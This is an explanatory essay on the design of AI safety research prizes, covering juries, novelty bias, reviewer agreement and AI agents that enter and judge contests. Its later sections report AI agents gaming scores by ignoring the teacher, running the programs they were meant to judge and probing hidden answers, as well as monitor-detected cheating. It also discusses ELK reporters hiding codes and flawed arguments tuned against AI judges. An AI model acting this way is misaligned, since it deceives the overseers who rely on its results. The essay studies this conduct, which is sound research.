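The organisers also made the network four times wider and half as deep, saying they wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A measurement by jamesrahenry suggests the change should help. At the size used in Phase 1, formulas and plain sampling were about equally accurate for the same amount of computing. With 1,024 neurons per layer, formulas stayed ahead until the network reached 48 layers, and the Phase 2 network had only 16. But the leading entrants in Phase 1 had used much better methods than plain sampling.

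This fits poorly with the announcement, in which the organisers said they ultimately wanted whichever method performed best. They had tried a neutral test, seen sampling do well and then picked a network that suited mechanistic methods. But they had good reasons to prefer a mechanistic method, since sampling can't find a catastrophe that occurs on one input in a billion. Large language models are also much wider than they are deep, so the new shape was arguably more realistic.

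The organisers had to change the task to favour mechanistic ideas through the score. They could have favoured those ideas through the contribution prize without changing the network, because the judges decide what counts as a good idea. The organisers made the change between phases, with new prize money, so nobody lost a Phase 1 prize because of it.

The organisers do not appear to have announced the results of either phase by early December 2026, although one entrant expected them to name the winners on 15 November. They have promised a report with the final leaderboard and a comparison of the methods. Until they publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether mechanistic methods did better in Phase 2, or whether the judges gave the contribution prizes to ideas that would not have won a prize on score alone.

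### A person-year on a formal problem

The contest is good evidence for the critics' claim that a score can send people toward an easier problem than the one the sponsor cares about, but weak evidence that the prize took anyone away from conceptual safety research. jamesrahenry works in security, and many other entrants seem to have come for the mathematics or the competition. Nobody has published a survey of what entrants would otherwise have done.

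Defenders of measurable targets can point out that the organisers learned something unexpected. The organisers had strong reasons to think mechanistic methods would win, but within weeks more than 300 entrants had given them a reason to reconsider how well those methods handle depth. A panel reading essays about cumulant propagation might have shared the organisers' optimism. People who favour better prize design can point to Team Puffi's second entry and trim_qewas's measurements, which only a jury could reward. But these entries support their case only if the judges look beyond the top ten.

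The clearest example of researchers spending too long on a well-defined problem comes from the Alignment Research Center itself and involved no prize. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe roughly a person-year of work on a conjecture related to the contest. They wanted a purely formal test for good mechanistic methods, because "mechanistic" has no exact definition and AI systems work much better with exact goals.

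The test was based on the sum of a method's squared errors as its budget grows. With random sampling, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic method would always do slightly better, so that its sum stayed finite, and they found such methods for several kinds of problem. After about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a key part of the conjecture, so the whole conjecture is very likely false.

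The test had another weakness, which also appeared in Phase 1. Sampling with evenly spread points often passes it, even though such sampling isn't mechanistic. The researchers still sometimes find the test useful as a goal for AI systems, but it can't replace their judgement about which methods they want.

Hilton and colleagues call the project a "strategic mistake", mainly because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem for them. The counterexample only slightly lowered their confidence in the broader research plan. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

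## Can judges recognise conceptual progress?

Conceptual safety research has no score, so a sponsor who wants to pay for it needs people to judge it. Four contests between 2017 and 2023 used human judges and paid about $620,000 in total.

| Contest | What it asked for | Who judged | Entries | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Any technical, philosophical or strategic idea for alignment | The organisers and the funder | About 100 | $60,000 |
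| ELK contest, 2022 | A way of training a truthful reporter | The Alignment Research Center | 197 | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | Ideas on two open problems in alignment | A few alignment researchers | 118 | $61,000, plus a few $1,000 mentions |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Reasons to revise views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be | A panel for Open Philanthropy | 135 | $225,000 |

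Nobody has a set of correct answers to check the judges against, either, but we can look at what became of some winning ideas. Researchers have also tested how panels treat new ideas and how often two panels agree.

### A prize that ran out of entrants

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize, and Paul Christiano paid for it. According to *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, they didn't want research on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems unless it was relevant to future systems smarter than people, which nobody could test at the time.

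| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

A summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000, but the four amounts it lists add up to $60,000, as do the individual awards in the organisers' announcements.

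At least two of the entries that judges chose for the AI alignment prize later became papers. The first round went so well that the organisers tripled the planned prize money. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) gave first prize to Scott Garrabrant for a post dividing Goodhart's law into four types. Garrabrant had left the post a fifth written for months and probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He and David Manheim later turned it into the paper that helps explain how contest scores fail. In the last round, Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared a first prize for the other entry, *Embedded Agency*.

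Entries fell even though the odds of winning improved. An entrant had about a 15% chance of an award in the first round and 40% in the last, and average winnings rose more than fivefold. The fall may look steeper than it was, because the organisers counted participants in the third round and allowed only one entry each in the fourth. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) thought two and a half months might be too short and more than doubled the time for the last round, but entries didn't recover.

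In the discussion under *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one organiser said that the novelty of the first rounds had attracted people and that the prize offered little money or prestige. The organiser thought that offering ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Some entrants thought the winners' polish had discouraged people. One suggested that newcomers had tried once and given up because the winning entries looked better than anything they could hope to produce.

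Alexander Turner, who won in the last two rounds, described how long it took him to fix a flaw in an idea for limiting an AI's side effects. He spent about five hours finding the solution, three formalising it, and another five making it look nice. Someone with the same idea but no time to polish it might have had a worse chance of winning, though the judges never tested this.

Other people complained that the prize rewarded work that would have happened anyway. In the second round, the top award went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, and a commenter under *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* saw no point in paying for a paper already in progress. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that a rule against this would push every winner to pretend they had done the work because of the prize.

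A jury prize did make a difference for some researchers. Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 for an essay setting out a research agenda. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, and probably would not have written the essay, or would have written it much later, without the prize. In this case the prize drew Kosoy toward conceptual writing and away from results that are easier to check.

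Turner was a student researching molecule design and worked on the side-effects idea in spare time. A few months after the last round, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) listed a $30,000 grant to Turner for alignment research. The prize may have helped, but the fund might have supported Turner without it.

The organiser concluded that beginners need small, regular rewards more than a contest with a few winners, and suggested paying people to study and to mentor others. Another commenter thought the prize had ended too early. People will spend six months developing an idea only if they trust that someone will still be paying at the end, and a sponsor may need more than a year to earn that trust.

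### Surviving a new counterexample

The Alignment Research Center judged partial progress on ELK without having to decide how close anyone was to a solution. It published a list of counterexamples, each describing a possible situation in which earlier proposals fail. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that handled every counterexample on the list, so that the judges needed a new one to break it. An original idea could win up to $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or was especially hard to break. When the center published a new counterexample, later entries had to handle that one too.

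Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round of judging for an idea that starts with an imagined thief, who puts a screen in front of a vault's camera showing a film of the diamond still in place. The thief makes ten attempts, putting the screen up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. In the first nine, the camera records the screen moving. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so a person watching the video sees nothing wrong.

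The truthful reporter gives the same answer in the ninth and tenth attempts, because the diamond is gone in both. The human simulator's answer changes from "gone" to "safe", although the theft is almost the same. Marks therefore proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal state changes only a little.

The center's counterexample is an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" hardly changes the AI's memory, but it reverses the sentence's meaning. A truthful reporter then has to reverse its answer, so it is penalized, while the human simulator may not be. The trainers could try to make the AI use a smoother kind of memory, but even in a smooth world, a small change in a ball's motion can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

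The counterexample counts as progress because it showed researchers that the approach depends on how the AI stores its knowledge. The next proposal may still be no closer to working, because the possible counterexamples may be endless.

The judges still had to use their discretion. Many entrants wanted to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI, because they thought true answers would be the most useful. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. The center thought this trick would almost always be available, so proposals that failed because of it received only $1,000. Other entrants blocked the trick, for example by allowing only very short answers and checking them against each other. To break these proposals, the judges had to imagine a reporter hiding its code in claims that nobody could check, such as claims about events on the dark side of the moon.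 They considered this a much stronger assumption, so they paid a full prize for these proposals.

The Alignment Research Center admits in its *ELK prize results* that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Some interesting ideas won nothing because they didn't meet the condition for a prize.

The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won $50,000. The average proposal earned about $1,390, compared with $250 in the earlier example of a prize for a full solution. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 for 20 to 30 hours of work, but was ineligible because he was on the center's board. He wasn't excited about the proposals as progress on alignment, but had learned the problem well enough to find fault with the center's report.

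Most entries explored approaches the center had already considered. Different people may arrive at the same approaches independently, or the published list may have led them there. The judges may also have found familiar ideas easier to understand. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The rules allowed prizes for ideas that weren't new to the center.

The original rules listed helping people understand the problem as a major purpose, and the Alignment Research Center later described its earlier prizes as partly for teaching. The Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton as winning money for two proposals. He later wrote the paper on random networks behind the 2026 contest. Another recipient, who had joined the forum about a month earlier, commented on its copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award was a reason to try harder.

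### A panel from a small field

The AI Alignment Awards covered two problems. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI learns the wrong goal in training and competently pursues it in new situations. The shutdown problem is how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and is otherwise good at its job. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work, but the largest award was $16,000. Open Philanthropy supported the shutdown contest with a $75,000 grant.

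Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable rules for such an AI conflict:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI prefers the one with the higher average benefit.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI prefers it, whatever the chance of shutdown. This keeps the AI from giving anything up to influence whether it gets shut down.

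Four possible actions are enough to show the problem:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Benefit if shut down | Benefit if not | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Under the first rule, the AI prefers A to B and C to D. Under the second, it prefers B to C, because 1 is more than 0 and 11 is more than 10, and D to A for the same reason. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which is a cycle.

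A judge can check this in a few minutes and be sure it is right. Elliott Thornley's entry, which won $16,000, also contained theorems about the shutdown problem. Juries may therefore prefer work they can verify, even when the contest has no score. But Thornley's theorems were also conceptual progress, because they showed which assumptions a solution has to give up.

Thornley's theorems generalised results by Nate Soares and colleagues, and Soares was one of the judges. This could be a sign that judges favour work that builds on their own ideas, although almost any serious entry would have had to start from Soares's work because he had helped to define the problem.

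The judges also awarded Thane Ruthenis $11,000 for a proposal on goal misgeneralisation that they did not expect to work. John Wentworth, another judge and the researcher who complains that the field chooses easy problems, didn't find the proposal very promising. But he thought it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem, for which a score prize would have paid nothing.

Before the deadline, commenters had criticised the panel as insular. One found that the four judges had only one first-author paper between them at a leading machine-learning conference. Another, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, expected established researchers to be suspicious of the large sum of money, the subjective criteria and the choice of judges from a small community. The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought seriously about the two problems,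 and that established researchers were not their main audience.

In a new field, the people best able to judge an idea are often the ones who framed the problem. Outside judges might be more open to other framings, but they could also miss an error that a specialist would notice at once.

### Paying for disagreement

In the AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge the beliefs behind its grants. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. At least four of the six winning essays gave reasons to think that advanced AI was further away or less dangerous than many people in AI safety believed. One argued that financial markets showed investors didn't expect such systems within 30 years. Another gave a default chance of under 1% to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves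 well in training while pursuing a different goal.

This is good evidence that judges can reward arguments they disagree with, at least when the sponsor asks for them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary contests, where nobody has told the judges to look for disagreement. Schukraft also doesn't report whether any of the essays changed the funder's mind.

The judges sometimes favoured an entry for its clear argument even though they rejected its conclusion, since a clear argument is easier for others to answer. This is sensible, but it puts rough early arguments at a disadvantage, much as Lotfi and colleagues fear that benchmarks disadvantage new methods.

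Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. This was a recognition prize, since the tournament wasn't an entry. Open Philanthropy also already knew the institute, having recommended $6.3 million in grants to it.

Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. None of the four contests is known to have tested this by giving the same entries to two panels, but researchers have done so elsewhere.

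### Lower marks for new ideas

The most relevant experiment on novelty took place in a contest for research ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school that offered $2,500 for each of the twelve best proposals on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers as judges and randomly gave each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The judges didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging.

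A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. To measure a proposal's novelty, the researchers calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. For example, a proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so it would score 50% if 33 of them were new.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points or so lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the topic, the author's record and the length of the proposal. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the mark. Judges seemed to like small departures from familiar work but not large ones.

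The judges closest to a proposal's subject also marked it about one point lower than those furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems, and they found no sign that judges were protecting their own interests. An ELK expert may likewise mark an ELK proposal down for flaws that a general machine-learning researcher wouldn't see.

Adding judges can worsen the effect of a bias against novelty. Suppose a novel idea deserves 7 points and a conventional one 6, but judges mark novel ideas down by 1.5 points on average. Each judge's comparison of the two also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three judges, the novel idea has a 33% chance of getting the higher average mark. With 30 judges, the chance falls to 9%, because the random errors mostly cancel out but the bias remains.

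The low marks may be deserved, because very novel proposals might be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues can't rule this out, because they could randomly assign the judges but not the novelty. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) found that novel grants tended to lead to more highly cited work, but it looked only at proposals that had won funding. If reviewers demand more of novel proposals, the few that pass should be unusually good, even if most of the rejected ones were bad.

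The pattern extends beyond one medical school. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study of a Swiss funding programme in which scientists with a record of novel work got lower ratings and were less likely to receive a grant. It suggests that reviewers may give too much weight to feasibility. A judge who asks whether an ELK proposal could work on today's systems might make the same mistake.

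### Two panels, two sets of winners

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger test, which covered 882 papers in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if both had chosen at random. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

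The committees agreed much less about the top papers, which are the ones that compete for prizes. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The committees considered how widely a paper would appeal as well as its quality. But even co-authors disagreed around a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

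Judges are better at recognising weak work than excellent work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on more than 80% of the poorer funding applications but on only about a third of the best ones. The jury of an ELK contest would probably reject the bad entries quite reliably but have great difficulty choosing the best of the rest.

More judges would help with this kind of disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the applications instead of from the reviewers or chance. If one reviewer has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has:

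reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.2, four reviewers have a combined reliability of 0.5, and it takes 12 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Three of the funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers for each application, but they used fewer than five on average.

Choosing better judges might not achieve much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers. Outside experts on the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Some disagreement is also useful, since reviewers who think alike may all miss the same flaw.

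Reviewers do sometimes agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that the experts assessing each proposal for a large European research programme, usually three, agreed closely both before and after discussing it. But they were applying an established procedure to ordinary research proposals, and judges of conceptual safety research have less of a shared standard.

If judges can recognise good work but can't rank it, a sponsor could set a minimum standard and pay everyone who meets it the same amount. The ELK contest came close to this with its $5,000 minimum prize. Equal prizes may make entrants more cautious, though, since a single large prize led to more novel entries in the Thermo Fisher software contest.

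Replacing people with AI systems could make juries more consistent. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models could agree with each other much more than human committees do, although models from different families sometimes agreed less than they would by chance. But as *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) points out, consistent judgements aren't necessarily correct. For example, ten copies of a model that prefers familiar arguments would all reject the same new argument.

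Sponsors could also ask judges narrower questions. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rated 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, philosophy and other subjects. They gave separate marks for how central the criticised point was, how strongly the critique attacked it, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was and how much of it was irrelevant. A contest that pays for counterexamples could use similar criteria. Separate marks for clarity and correctness would let a sponsor check whether a jury had picked the best-written arguments instead of the best ones.

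## Does it matter that AI systems now enter and win contests?

The debate about prizes has mostly been about how people divide their time. But many entrants now work with language models, as in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, and a top-ranked system in the 2026 ARC Prize consisted largely of AI agents writing and testing programs. If AI systems do most of the labor, a prize awarded for scores may take little time away from conceptual research. The prize money may also go mainly toward computing that the sponsor could have bought directly.

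### What AI agents do with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving an open research problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. A weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as GPT-2 did for GPT-4 in the experiment by Burns and colleagues, and the agents look for the training method that gets the most out of the stronger model. Their score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

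PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (best possible student − weak teacher)

The best possible student is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the best possible student gets 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven, because the agents worked 800 hours in total, perhaps seven times as many as the two researchers, and could invent new methods. Even so, their work cost about $22 an hour, which is very cheap for research.

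Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other kinds of task, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's own training of Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

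The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent had the strong model pick it and ignore the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out some hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The White-Box Estimation Challenge's limit of ten a day is far looser, so it mattered that its score prizes depended on completely new networks.

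Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a similar approach on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to retrain a small model. Their score was the geometric mean of the model's improvement on three to five benchmarks, so they had to improve it on all of them. For example, closing 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

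The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A sponsor who wants a score prize to produce useful methods should therefore use several benchmarks.

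Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The experiment is better evidence of the value of making many attempts than of who has better ideas. Most score prizes also pay for the best of many attempts, so agents would have the same advantage in a contest.

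A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score.

In a more realistic trial in the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The result was better than the half-point gain in April, but Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the same audit score used in the comparison.

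All of these faults already had tests. Chen and colleagues cite eliciting latent knowledge as a problem that is much harder to supervise, and they point out that agents have nothing to work on when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Another version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

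### What happens to human effort

An entrant with a 10% chance of winning $50,000 can spend up to $5,000 and still break even on average. That buys 33 hours of work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, or 227 hours from an agent at $22 an hour. Other entrants can do the same, and the prize may then go to whoever spends the most on computing. A sponsor could instead run the agents itself for $18,000 and keep the other $32,000.

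A contest might still produce a wider variety of ideas. In the April experiment, each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internals. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, well short of 0.97. Many teams with different interests could be just as varied, unless they all rely on the same few models. In the August study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used one published technique.

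Cheap agents also change the calculation based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In the earlier example, an extra hour on failure rates was worth $100 and displaced $50 worth of ELK research. If an agent can do that hour's work for $22, a person's hour on failure rates is worth only $22, and its net value falls from $50 to −$28. Paying people to do this work is then a mistake, even though the work is still useful.

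Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-specified problems and free people for vaguer, riskier ones. A theorist also has less reason to enter a contest against hundreds of agents. Both points weaken the critics' claim that score prizes take people away from conceptual research. But agents may produce many fairly good results on scored problems, and the experiments with gems and genes suggest that a fairly good result can stop people from looking for a better one.

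### A counterexample that a computer can check

AI systems can also do theoretical work that has no score, if there is a reliable way to check the answer. For example, the Alignment Research Center announced on 4 December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a key part of a conjecture on which the center's researchers had spent about a person-year.

The conjecture was that some mechanistic method always keeps the sum of its squared errors finite, which random sampling can't do. Neyman and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output depends only on the first ten bits of its input, so there are only 1,024 different cases. Random sampling keeps drawing cases it has already drawn, so its expected error never reaches zero. A method that uses the network's structure can check each case once, so it makes no error after 1,024 checks and its total stays finite.

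One counterexample can disprove a claim like this. Hilton and colleagues verified theirs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model or a panel of judges. The result is also conceptual progress, because it shows that a finite total can't serve as the general test the researchers wanted for mechanistic methods. They have mostly given up this line of research.

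The researchers couldn't use Lean to judge how much the counterexample mattered. If it had only depended on careless wording, they could have reworded the conjecture and carried on. After studying it closely, they concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle, but that it didn't refute their weaker claim that mechanistic methods can at least match random sampling.

A sponsor could have offered $50,000 for a proof or disproof and used Lean to check the entries. People would still have had to come up with the conjecture and work out what its failure meant.

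*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether it improves a numerical score, and they can check ordinary science and mathematics with experiments and proofs. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. By this definition, the work that defined the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was conceptual research, but Einstein's theory of relativity was not, because others could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith was most optimistic about automating work that experiments or proofs can check, and the results of 2026 fit that view.

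A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The April experiment is an example, since someone had to think of PGR before agents could increase it.

### Results that nobody understands

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many problems are very hard to compute. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the results came with Lean certificates, but that apparently no one had yet understood almost any of the proofs. If such a proof were entered for a prize that rewards proofs, the sponsor would have to pay, but the judges of a contribution prize would have little to reward until someone explained it.

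Theoretical computer scientists have the same problem with conference papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC is one of the field's leading conferences, and its 2027 edition has experimental rules:

- Each author can appear on at most five submissions.
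- Authors give their names, and the organisers publish every submission.
- An author has to explain the work in a video of about 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers can use language models but have to disclose how.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible, so AI can help with the slides but can't give the talk. The instructions also allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

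About 800 papers competed in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. The number still doubled under the limit of five, though the limit may have prevented a larger rise. STOC's *Call for Papers* gives 1 February 2027 as the decision date, so it is too early to say whether the videos help reviewers.

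A jury prize could limit entries and ask finalists to explain their work. Watching a 25-minute video for each of the 197 entries in the ELK contest would take 82 hours, but videos from ten finalists would take only about four. A live conversation might be better, because judges could ask what happens if an assumption fails. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty recommends something similar for hiring. They want departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onward and to test thoroughly whether candidates understand them.

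These rules have drawbacks. Anonymous judging, which the Inter-AI Morality Prize uses, is impossible if the jury sees entrants speak, although a jury could choose its finalists anonymously and talk to them afterwards. Limits on entries can also make a prize less open to newcomers if they are stricter for people who haven't published before. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows most authors 20 papers but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field.

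Sponsors don't always need entrants to understand their own work. A counterexample is equally valid whoever submits it. Understanding matters more if the sponsor also wants to bring people into the field, as the ELK contest's sponsor did.

### AI systems as judges

More entries mean more judging, so sponsors may want AI systems to do some of it. STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs, find earlier work and understand technical points, but expects reviewers to evaluate the paper themselves. This suits a prize for proofs better than an ELK contest, where most of the judging is deciding whether an idea matters.

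Carlsmith considers evaluation one of the main obstacles to automating alignment research. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI system on their verdicts, or keep adjusting the system until its work improves. If they can't, the system may learn to appeal to their biases, or produce work they can't assess. Using an AI judge raises the same problem, because someone has to check its verdicts. People have settled few disputes by argument in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future, so there is little to check those verdicts against.

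Carlsmith still thinks some progress is possible. Philosophers often agree about whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments and measure whether AI help makes people better at finding them. A sponsor could test an AI judge this way before a contest, but planted mistakes would test only for errors that people know how to invent.

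AI entrants make it harder for judges to catch errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training AI systems to win human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. In other fields, experiments or later work usually expose such errors, but in alignment people may discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

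An entrant could create a similar effect in an afternoon. Suppose an AI judge wrongly approves 5% of flawed arguments. If an entrant's agent writes 100 different flawed arguments and tries each on a copy of the judge, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. The entrant is then using the judge's verdicts like leaderboard scores to choose what to submit, and may not even know that the winning argument is wrong.

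Keeping the AI judge secret would help, but less than a hidden test set does, because AI systems with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. People can be fooled too, but entrants can't try 100 drafts on a human judge before the deadline.

### Which prizes gain and which lose

| Prize | Effect of AI entrants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score prize on fixed public cases | Loses | Agents find shortcuts, and the sponsor could run them itself |
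| Score prize with several hidden tests | Loses less | Shortcuts are harder to find, but much of the money still pays for computing |
| Prize for a proof or counterexample | Gains | A program can check any number of formal entries |
| Prize for new safety tests | Gains | Agents need something to measure before they can improve it |
| Jury prize with unlimited entries | Loses | Writing an entry becomes cheap, but judging it doesn't |
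| Jury prize with few entries and interviews | Gains | It pays for work that agents can't yet do by raising a score |

Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace finding and testing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research. That would favour contests like SafeBench, which reward new tests, but people would still have to examine the winning tests carefully. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once AI agents also write the measures, a hidden flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that relies on it.

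Prizes for proofs may increasingly go to whoever has the best AI. Fortnow asks whether departments that hire on the strength of AI-assisted papers are rewarding skilful prompting and access to expensive models. Prizes have the same problem, and access can be even more unequal, since the model that found the Alignment Research Center's counterexample isn't available to the public. A sponsor could give every entrant the same model and computing budget, so that winning depended more on the entrant's ideas. But those ideas may add little when the problem has a good measure for scoring entries. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well.
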